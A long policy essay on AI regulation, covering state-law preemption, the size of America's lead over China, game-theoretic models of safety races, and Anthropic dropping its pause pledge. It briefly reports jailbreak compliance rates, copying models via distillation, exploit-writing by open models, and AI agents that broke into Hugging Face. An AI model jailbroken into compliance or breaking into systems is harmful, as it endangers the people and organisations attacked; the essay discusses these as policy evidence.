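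State laws have also become more alike without action by Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the version of the RAISE Act Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that spent over $100 million on computing power, and defined serious harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Three months later, New York replaced both provisions with ones much like California's, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as aligning the two laws. CSIS thinks California's SB 53 became a benchmark for other states once it passed.

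Federal preemption would remove the overlap between state laws. At Rinehart's highest estimate for the early RAISE draft, complying with three state laws would take 8,430 hours in the first year, and complying with one federal law would take 2,810. The saving of 5,620 hours is worth $5.6 million at $1,000 an hour, or 0.28% of the imaginary company's revenue. The true saving is probably much smaller, because one safety framework can serve all three states.

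The public's loss would depend on what replaced the state laws. The ten-year moratorium that Congress dropped in 2025 included no federal safety duties, so it would have left developers with voluntary promises. A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred states from going further would keep the published frameworks but remove Illinois's audits. A federal minimum that states could exceed would protect the audits but leave most of the overlapping requirements in place.

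The national reach of state laws and the risk that they will diverge are better arguments for preemption than the current cost of compliance. A California rule on frontier models affects users in Texas who had no vote on it. Developers can manage three similar laws, but the next ten may not be similar. State rules on how businesses use AI also reach far more companies than the frontier laws do. Rinehart cites an official estimate that tens of thousands of businesses could have to follow new California rules on automated decisions and spend up to 360 hours each on compliance in the first year. But an argument for preempting those rules doesn't automatically justify preempting duties that fall on a handful of frontier developers.

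On the other side, states can try out rules before the whole country has to live with them. CSIS points out that the heaviest bills failed and the lighter ones became law, and sees the survivors as a starting point for Congress. There are also gentler ways to reduce duplication. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules with equivalent incident reporting, so that a developer could follow those instead of California's. (SB 53 also preempts cities and counties, so California has done to its own local governments roughly what it doesn't want Congress to do to California.)

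Because President Trump can't cancel state laws by executive order, the administration has turned to lawsuits and funding. Its AI Action Plan asks federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award money. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework that would override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, is closer to an exchange. It would give frontier developers federal duties much like those in the state laws, and block state laws on AI development for three years.

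## Whether regulation lets China or other rivals take the lead

The rules that frontier developers face so far cost them little compared with what they spend on models. But a small cost could still matter if America is in a close race with its rivals, which is the international half of the competitiveness argument.

### The argument in four steps

The White House declared in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning it "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) announcement. Under the plan, federal agencies were to find and repeal rules that could hinder AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*.

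In September 2026, Trump used competition with China as an argument against slowing AI development. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reported that on the 12th the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated slowdown of the industry. The next day, Trump told journalists in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would itself help with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

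Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Oversight slows American developers.
2. Their rivals don't slow down as well.
3. The American lead is small enough to lose.
4. Losing it would be worse than the harm that oversight prevents.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A delay wouldn't matter much if the lead were several years, or if Chinese developers slowed down whenever American ones did. In practice the rival is China, which according to Anthropic's paper *2028* (2026) is the only other country with well-resourced and highly talented labs chasing the frontier.

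### How long the lead is

The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because China's best-known models are of this kind. Raschka took each model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

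Other measures mostly give a longer lead. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability, one of several results in its *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months.

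| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Freedom Frequency | 12 November | Wang's judgement of American and Chinese labs | 6 to 9 months |
| Epoch AI | 16 October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 23 September | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
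| AISI | July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May | General index, average since January | 4 months |

Raschka's figure varies a lot with the release calendar. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 24 October, when it was about 53 days behind by the same measure. Because the figure already varies this much without a safety review, the effect of a one-month review would be hard to detect.

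Comparing open and closed models can also overstate or understate the lead. Raschka points out that American labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and at least one unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July hack. If they did reach them earlier, the true lead is longer. But Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private too, and a private Chinese model better than Kimi would make the lead shorter.

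The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to ability. The lead is short by either measure, and a rule that actually delayed American developers by several months could erase most of it.

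Evidence that existing rules have had that effect is harder to find. Epoch AI put the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026, when SB 53 was in force. Britain's institute found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Neither trend is strong evidence about the effect of regulation, because several larger influences on the lead were also changing.

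### Chips, power and people

America's biggest advantage is computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images to identify the site's cooling equipment, estimates from this how much electricity the computers could draw, and then uses Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips are probably inside. By this estimate, the site matches 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3% and 12% if the Colossus 2 figure is exact.

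Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's total computing capacity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment puts the ratio at about ten to one, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). The gap in new chips is wider, with Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expecting Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Chinese companies can also buy, rent or smuggle foreign chips, which is probably why their total capacity is larger than Huawei's output suggests.

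American export controls keep the most advanced chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. Changing those controls could affect who leads much more than a disclosure law would. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and the estimate may well be optimistic. But even six months, a quarter of its upper figure, would outweigh the delay from several one-month reviews.

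China's main physical advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it close the gap with the US. For now, Chinese developers are shorter of chips than of power. The problem for American companies is closer to the opposite, and their executives repeatedly name energy as a bottleneck. The US administration has selected federal sites for data centres and offered money for transmission lines. However, the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit up to August 2026, found no evidence yet that the plan had delivered extra power or faster grid connections.

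The United States has an advantage over China in AI funding and talent. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Wang argues that American labs can attract researchers from around the world, including many from China, because they have higher revenue and offer more computing power.

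If Chinese developers have a seventh or a tenth of the computing power, one would expect them to be more than a few months behind. One reason they aren't is that computing power isn't everything, as the relatively cheap training of most of Anthropic's 2026 models shows. Another may be that Chinese developers learn from American models.

### Copying from American models

In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This can save a lot of expensive trial and error. American companies forbid competitors to distill their models, and Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing it on a large scale, partly to make up for their lack of chips. Sheehan also links China's reliance on distillation to its limited computing power.

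If this is how China keeps up, an American slowdown would slow China too. An analysis summarised by ChinaTechNews compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier, who slows when the boat does.

The comparison holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, which is disputed. Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3, its previous model, to its own changes in architecture. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, 佘 (2026) points out that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and argues that this refutes the claim that Chinese models owe everything to copying.

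It probably does refute that claim, but the claim is extreme. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so Moonshot had built the base model before the new defences could affect it. The defences may also have been easy to get round. Before K3.1 Pro appeared, Chinese companies had gone about three months without releasing a flagship model, which some observers took as a sign that the crackdown was working. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the crackdown and export controls among the reasons Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. None of this gives a reliable estimate of how much of China's progress comes from copying, though the share is probably well above zero and well below 100%.

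### What a delay costs

A month's delay to a model's release can leave a developer's lead almost unchanged if development continues in the meantime, but repeated pauses in development can eliminate it. For example, suppose an American developer is three months ahead of a Chinese rival and both normally progress at the same rate. If the American developer paused development for a month on three occasions while its rival kept working, it would lose its lead.

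Officials might hold a new model for a month while the developer's researchers carry on with the next one. The public gets the model a month late, and the developer's lead in released models falls from three months to two. If officials hold every later model for a month too, each release is a month late, but the delays don't add up because the researchers keep working, so the lead stays at two months.

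Now suppose the rule stops the work itself. The developer normally finishes a new generation of models every four months, but now it must also pause work for a month in each generation. It needs five months to make four months of progress, so it moves at 80% of its old speed. It loses 0.2 months of its three-month lead every month, and the lead is gone after 3/0.2 = 15 months.

That calculation assumes the rival keeps its full speed. If a share *s* of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, that share also slows to 80%, and the rival's speed becomes 1 − 0.2*s*. The lead then shrinks by 0.2(1 − *s*) months each month and lasts for 15/(1 − *s*) months. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying, the lead lasts 30 months, and if all of it does, the rival never catches up.

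| What happens to a three-month lead | After 15 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperwork slows the developer by 1%** | 2.85 months | 2.7 months |
| **Every release waits a month while work continues** | 2 months | 2 months |
| **Work stops one month in five, rival copies everything** | 3 months | 3 months |
| **Work stops one month in five, rival copies half** | 1.5 months | No lead |
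| **Work stops one month in five, rival copies nothing** | No lead | Rival is 3 months ahead |

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 resemble the paperwork case. They impose no waiting period, and their estimated cost is well under 1% of what a large developer earns or invests. Even if they slowed a developer by 1%, a three-month lead would take 25 years to disappear.

Voluntary testing before release mostly delays the release while development continues. The June 2026 order gives officials up to 30 days with a model, and release delays that summer were shorter. But developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones, and the administration's unpublished framework may restrict their own staff's use of a model while officials review it. If researchers can't use their best tool for a month, their work slows down and the review starts to resemble a halt in development. Reviewers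 could avoid most of this slowdown by letting the company keep using the model internally, but the risks of internal use would remain.

The September accord is harder to classify because its controls apply during training. Monitoring a training run needn't delay it, but stopping the run to fix a fault would, and nobody yet knows how often companies will do that. Mandatory testing and licensing of releases would work like voluntary testing if officials always finished on time, but a regulator that could refuse a release could also delay it indefinitely. A law requiring a permit before each new training run would come closest to stopping work in every cycle.

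The slowdown that the company heads endorsed in September would have the same effect unless Chinese developers joined it. Trump was responding to that proposal when he talked about China, and his remark is a serious objection to an American slowdown but a very weak one to a duty to publish a safety framework. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from applying an argument about stopping research to rules that let research continue.

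The calculation leaves out the possibility that progress speeds up. If AI doubled the pace of AI research, a two-month lead would represent as much progress as a four-month lead does now, and each month of delay would give up twice as much progress. Anthropic expects something like this, arguing that more computing power lets a lab run more experiments and find more improvements, which its models can then help extend. Faster progress would make repeated stoppages more dangerous for the leader, but delaying a single release still wouldn't amount to a stoppage.

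### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese companies have to pass an official check before they offer many AI products to the public, which is more than any American frontier law requires. Yet American politicians often talk as if Chinese developers worked without rules. China introduced its first major AI rules in 2021, according to ChinaTechNews, and Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* calls the framework China has built since extensive.

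China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard published in 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Since September 2025, separate rules have required companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

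China's testing and registration process is close to licensing for consumer products, and it can be slow. One developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time and that the process took months. But the tests deal largely with political content, discrimination and privacy. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a more powerful model and use it for its own research without registering it. The rules therefore mostly delay domestic releases and let development continue.

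Official attention to frontier risks is more recent. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and its use to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for closer monitoring of AI risks but don't specify a test for frontier models. President Xi Jinping called for strong regulation and oversight at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China's ambassador to the United Nations proposed "a consensus-based global governance framework" that September. These statements commit Beijing to little, and it has an interest in looking responsible while Washington rejects international controls.

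There is also much more evidence that China enforces rules against AI misuse than that it enforces standards on catastrophic risk. The Cyberspace Administration announced in June 2025 that its campaign against misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. But Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites CAISI tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

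At least one developer has shown restraint. Before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and deliberately reduced it. Maier describes the company's account as unusually frank for a launch announcement. Moonshot's reasons are unclear, and one company's choice isn't a national policy. Still, the company gave up some capability while competing with rivals, which would be surprising if the simplest version of the competitiveness argument were true.

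China's experience gives only modest support to the idea that a country can test models before release and stay competitive. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier under rules that would alarm many American companies, but those rules barely affect the work that determines who leads.

### Thieves, copiers and customers

Safety rules that require better security might protect the American lead, because a rival that steals the best model's weights catches up at once. Suppose better security would delay a developer by half a month, and a theft would wipe out a three-month lead. The security work then protects the lead on balance if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 0.5/3, or about 17 percentage points. A reduction that large is more plausible for a developer with poor defences than for one whose defences are already good. Preventing theft could also keep the weights from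 reaching criminals.

Existing American laws do fairly little to keep rivals from stealing or copying models. SB 53, for example, sets no minimum level of security for model weights. A testing rule could go further by having outsiders try to break in. It could also check how easily someone can extract enough answers to train a copy. Even a delay before release holds up copiers, since they can't collect a model's answers until they have access to it. A rival that depends on copying would therefore gain less from a release review than one that doesn't.

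Opponents of restrictions have a strong argument that they could drive foreign customers to Chinese companies. Export controls and limited releases threaten to give those companies a victory in foreign sales as well as development, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A foreign business that lost access to Fable in June 2026 had good reason to look for a model that Washington couldn't cut off, such as an open model, which no government can easily withdraw once a company has downloaded it.

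Chinese models also compete on price. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. When Kimi launched, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, against 58 for Claude. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also found Chinese open models much cheaper to use. Many customers don't need the best model, so a small lead in performance may not keep them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers, short of chips and encouraged by Beijing, are competing on things other than frontier performance.

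In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American companies' chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Anthropic, however, says businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open models than closed frontier ones. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many foreign customers switched because of the June restrictions.

The worry about customers is a good argument against sudden, unexplained bans on foreign users, like the one in June. It applies less well to disclosure or to a short test with known rules. A bank in Singapore has no obvious reason to drop an American model because its developer published a safety framework, and might find the framework reassuring. With a predictable review, developers would lose some sales to customers who wanted the model immediately, but the rest probably care more about price and availability.

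### What the lead is worth

The last step of the argument is to compare harms. Anthropic makes the most detailed case for keeping the lead. It expects advanced AI to let an authoritarian government watch and repress people without many human enforcers, and it describes the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing would have been first to use its ability to find software flaws. These dangers are serious, and people who support strict safety rules can also want to avoid them.

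The harm from losing the lead depends partly on whether the loss would be temporary. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a race with a permanent winner. Anthropic expects a continuing contest and says that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line. Losing a month would matter much less if a country that falls behind can catch up a few months later than if an early advantage keeps growing. Nobody knows which of these is right.

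The value of a lead also depends partly on how the leader uses it. With early access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Developers of open models follow within months. One such model, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. Defenders can use the lead to repair software before attackers everywhere have a similar tool. An early-access period for trusted partners, like the one in the June order, gives defenders time to do this. It shortens the lead in public releases but may still make people safer.

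Trump's hope that winning will deal with the risks is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Being ahead helps against a hostile government that wants to use AI first, but by itself it does nothing to stop a leading developer from losing control of its own model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

Suppose a testing rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe from an American model by one percentage point and raises the chance that China takes the lead by two points. The rule is worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. If the rule raises the chance of losing the lead by only a tenth of a point, it is worth having as long as losing the lead would be less than ten times as bad as the catastrophe. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But to be worth having, a rule that stops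 research for one month in five would need to prevent much more harm than one that barely delays development.

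## How competition affects safety when rules bind one developer or all

In September 2026, the heads of four leading developers said they wanted a coordinated slowdown. A company can sincerely want this and still refuse to slow down alone, because its customers, investors and researchers may move to a rival that keeps going. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and none gets far ahead of the others. On this argument, a rule that binds every developer lets each be as careful as it already wanted to be. A rule that binds only some could let the others pull ahead, which is what people who make the competitiveness argument fear.

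### A race between two teams

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking more risk. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

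Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by going below *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − 0.2 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5*s*. The rival therefore holds back only if 0.5*s* is at least *s* − 0.2, which is true when *s* is 0.4 or lower. The leader chooses 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 0.6.

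This agrees with the paper's formula, in which the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It is also the best case. If the rival chose a safety level of 0.1, the leader would have to drop to 0.3 to win, and neither team could then do better by changing its own safety level.

Suppose a law requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.9. The rival can no longer undercut the leader, so the leader wins with complete safety, and both teams are better off than without the law. If the law binds only the leader, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.7. It does so because winning this way is worth more to it than the payoff of 0.45 from letting the leader win.

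| Minimum safety level | Winner | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Leader | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **0.9 for both teams** | Leader | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **0.9 for the leader only** | Rival | About 0.3 | About 0.35 | About 0.7 |
| **0.5 for the leader only** | Rival | About 0.7 | About 0.15 | About 0.3 |

The strict one-sided rule halves the risk but leaves the leader slightly worse off. The weak one-sided rule is worse than no rule, because it slows the leader enough that the rival wins with very little safety. In this example, any one-sided minimum between 0.4 and 0.6 increases the risk.

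In this model, a one-sided rule either changes nothing or makes the leader lose the race. The leader could still win under a minimum of 0.9 that applied only to it if it were ahead by at least 0.45, but with a gap that large it would have chosen 0.9 without the rule.

The rival prefers a common rule to no rule, but would most like only the leader to obey. It would have reason to sign an agreement and then to cheat, so a common rule needs some way to check compliance.

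### How bad a rival's win would be

A legislator choosing between the strict one-sided rule and no rule need not share the teams' enmity. If the teams behave as before, and the legislator values a safe win by the leader at 1 and a safe win by the rival at *v*, the one-sided rule is worth about 0.7*v* and no rule is worth 0.4. The rule is therefore better if *v* is above roughly 0.57.

Someone who thinks a safe Chinese win would be almost as good as a safe American one should support the rule, even though it would make America lose the race. Someone who puts *v* at 0.5 should narrowly oppose it. For someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, the rule has no value. These three people could disagree about the rule even if they agreed on every probability. All of them would prefer a rule that bound both sides, if they could get one.

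The same calculation gives a very different result when both teams are American. The companies may care a lot about which of them wins, but most of the public has little reason to, so *v* is close to 1. A company's complaint that a rule would help a domestic rival is therefore a much weaker argument against the rule than a complaint that it would help a foreign rival.

Enmity also makes the race more dangerous. In the example, raising it from 0.5 to 1 would lower the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing serves a country's interests. It argues that people may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.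 If racing does provoke opponents, a government that treats the race as unavoidable helps to cause it.

### What rivals learn from disclosure

According to the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice*, danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, which is an awkward finding for supporters of disclosure. The body of the paper qualifies this. Ignorance is always safest, but whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters.

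| Two teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1** | No risk | 56% | 42% |
| **Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2** | No risk | 33% | 42% |

These percentages come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but when teams also know their rivals' capabilities, they take risks if the race is close. Learning about rivals makes the race safer in the first row and more dangerous in the second.

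To the extent that the finding applies to AI, it is a reason against publishing information about capabilities, such as test scores, forecasts of the next model's abilities, or figures on how much AI is speeding up a company's research. Companies already publish much of this without a law requiring it, and rivals can test a released model themselves, so a system card adds fairly little to what they can find out. Information about unreleased models is more sensitive, so SB 53's confidential summaries seem sensible for those models.

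The finding doesn't count against publishing safety practices, because a developer that can see its rivals taking the same precautions has less reason to fear that they will undercut it. Some information is hard to classify as being about either safety or capability. For example, a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon also shows rivals how capable the model is. A developer could send that result to a regulator and publish only the safeguards it added.

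Knowing that a rival is close behind may tempt a developer to cut corners, but an agreement to slow down is hard to keep if nobody can tell whether a rival has pulled ahead. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance when going too fast could cause a disaster for both. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

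### When regulating a race does harm

In the Armstrong model, a strict enough common rule leaves neither team worse off, but such a rule can make developers worse off in the model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) present in *To regulate or not*. Each developer either takes precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and works faster. Skipping them risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy does better.

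Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a probability *p* of a setback that costs it everything. Suppose also that the final prize is so close and so large that little else matters. If two careful developers earn 1 each, two careless ones earn 1.5(1 − *p*) each because they finish sooner. A careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, so it earns 3(1 − *p*) and the careful one gets almost nothing.

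If *p* is 0.5, two careless developers earn 0.75 each, so both would be better off being careful. But a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them earns 1.5, so carelessness spreads. Han and colleagues call the range of *p* where this happens the dilemma zone, and at this speed it runs from about 0.33 to about 0.78. Above that range, skipping precautions is so risky that developers learn to be careful without a rule. Below it, the extra speed is worth the risk to the developers, and forcing them to be careful lowers their average gains.

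If the prize is far away, developers depend on steady income in the meantime, and careful strategies tend to spread by themselves. In some of these cases, developers are more cautious than is good for them.

This gives opponents of regulation a reasonable point, since a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can't tell whether a rule will help. But for catastrophic risk, the lower boundary is badly misleading because the model measures welfare by the developers' own payoffs. In the main version, the setback hurts only the developer that caused it, and an extension that spreads the harm among the competing developers gets similar results. A one-in-three chance of disaster may be a reasonable risk for two companies competing for a huge prize, but not for the people who would die in the disaster.

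The same research group then looked for a remedy that doesn't require a regulator to know the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which two developers can agree to work safely before they start. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. If one signs and then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without penalty.

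In the simulations, most developers refuse to sign when the risk is low, so the scheme doesn't suppress useful risk-taking. In much of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to sign, work safely with others who sign, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refuses. This leads to less unsafe behaviour than punishment alone. However, some cheats survive if punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

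This argument for voluntary commitments is better than the ones most of their defenders make, but it depends on the punishment. The 2023 White House commitments and the September 2026 accord have none. SB 53 has penalties, but a developer's promises under it don't depend on what rivals promise, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with the value of getting ahead.

The 2021 paper also notes a difference between AI and vaccines. A vaccine developer has to show the authorities that its product is safe before profiting from it, so skipping safety steps may gain the developer nothing. An AI developer can usually release its model and start earning without first showing that it is safe.

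### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan's November 2026 model covers how fast labs move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A slower lab has more time to learn how to make its models safe but is less likely to win the commercial prize.

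| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 18 months | 75% |
| **Two labs race** | 28 months | 53% |
| **Common rule that adds at most 12 months** | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule with no limit on delay** | 69 months | 6% |

The three labs race because each counts only a third of the danger it adds and hopes to take the prize from the other two. A racing lab would accept another month of delay only if it reduced danger 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they decided together. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. A voluntary pledge to slow down would fail because each lab would gain by breaking it.

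Gan finds that when safety research becomes 25% more productive, labs respond by going faster. Risk falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the labs had kept their old pace. Gan concludes that the September accord can reduce risk through its audits but won't slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced the assumed pace. The model therefore can't show that competition causes the pace of real labs. It also leaves out foreign rivals, so in the model no Chinese lab can overtake the labs that obey the 69-month rule.

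*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if each developer expects a rival to launch first, and a catastrophe would hurt them all equally, the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect their decisions, and they race however terrible it would be. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, the rival holds back at some point because it prefers a fairly safe defeat to a very risky victory. Whether a developer holds back depends largely on whether it believes its restraint would make a disaster less likely or only change who causes it.

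### What the models leave out

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume every team loses the same amount in a disaster. Their model also includes nobody outside the race. A team that is far enough ahead in the model therefore chooses complete safety. A real company with no close rivals could still skip precautions, because most of the people it might harm are neither its owners nor its customers. Competition makes the problem worse, but it isn't the only reason for a rule.

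Other omissions in the Armstrong model make one-sided rules look worse than they are. The model assumes that all safety work slows a team down, but publishing a safety framework barely slows a large developer, and better security can protect its lead. The model also assumes a single race. Real developers release new AI models every few months, so one that loses a round can win the next, and a rival that learns by copying the leader slows down when the leader does. A one-sided rule that would make a developer lose the race in the model might delay a real developer by a few weeks.

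Nobody has measured enmity or a real developer's safety level either, so a figure such as 0.57 illustrates the argument but does not show which side is right. The companies' own policies provide some evidence of whether they think this way.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with a policy that contains no such general commitment.

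Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because of "a collective action problem", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

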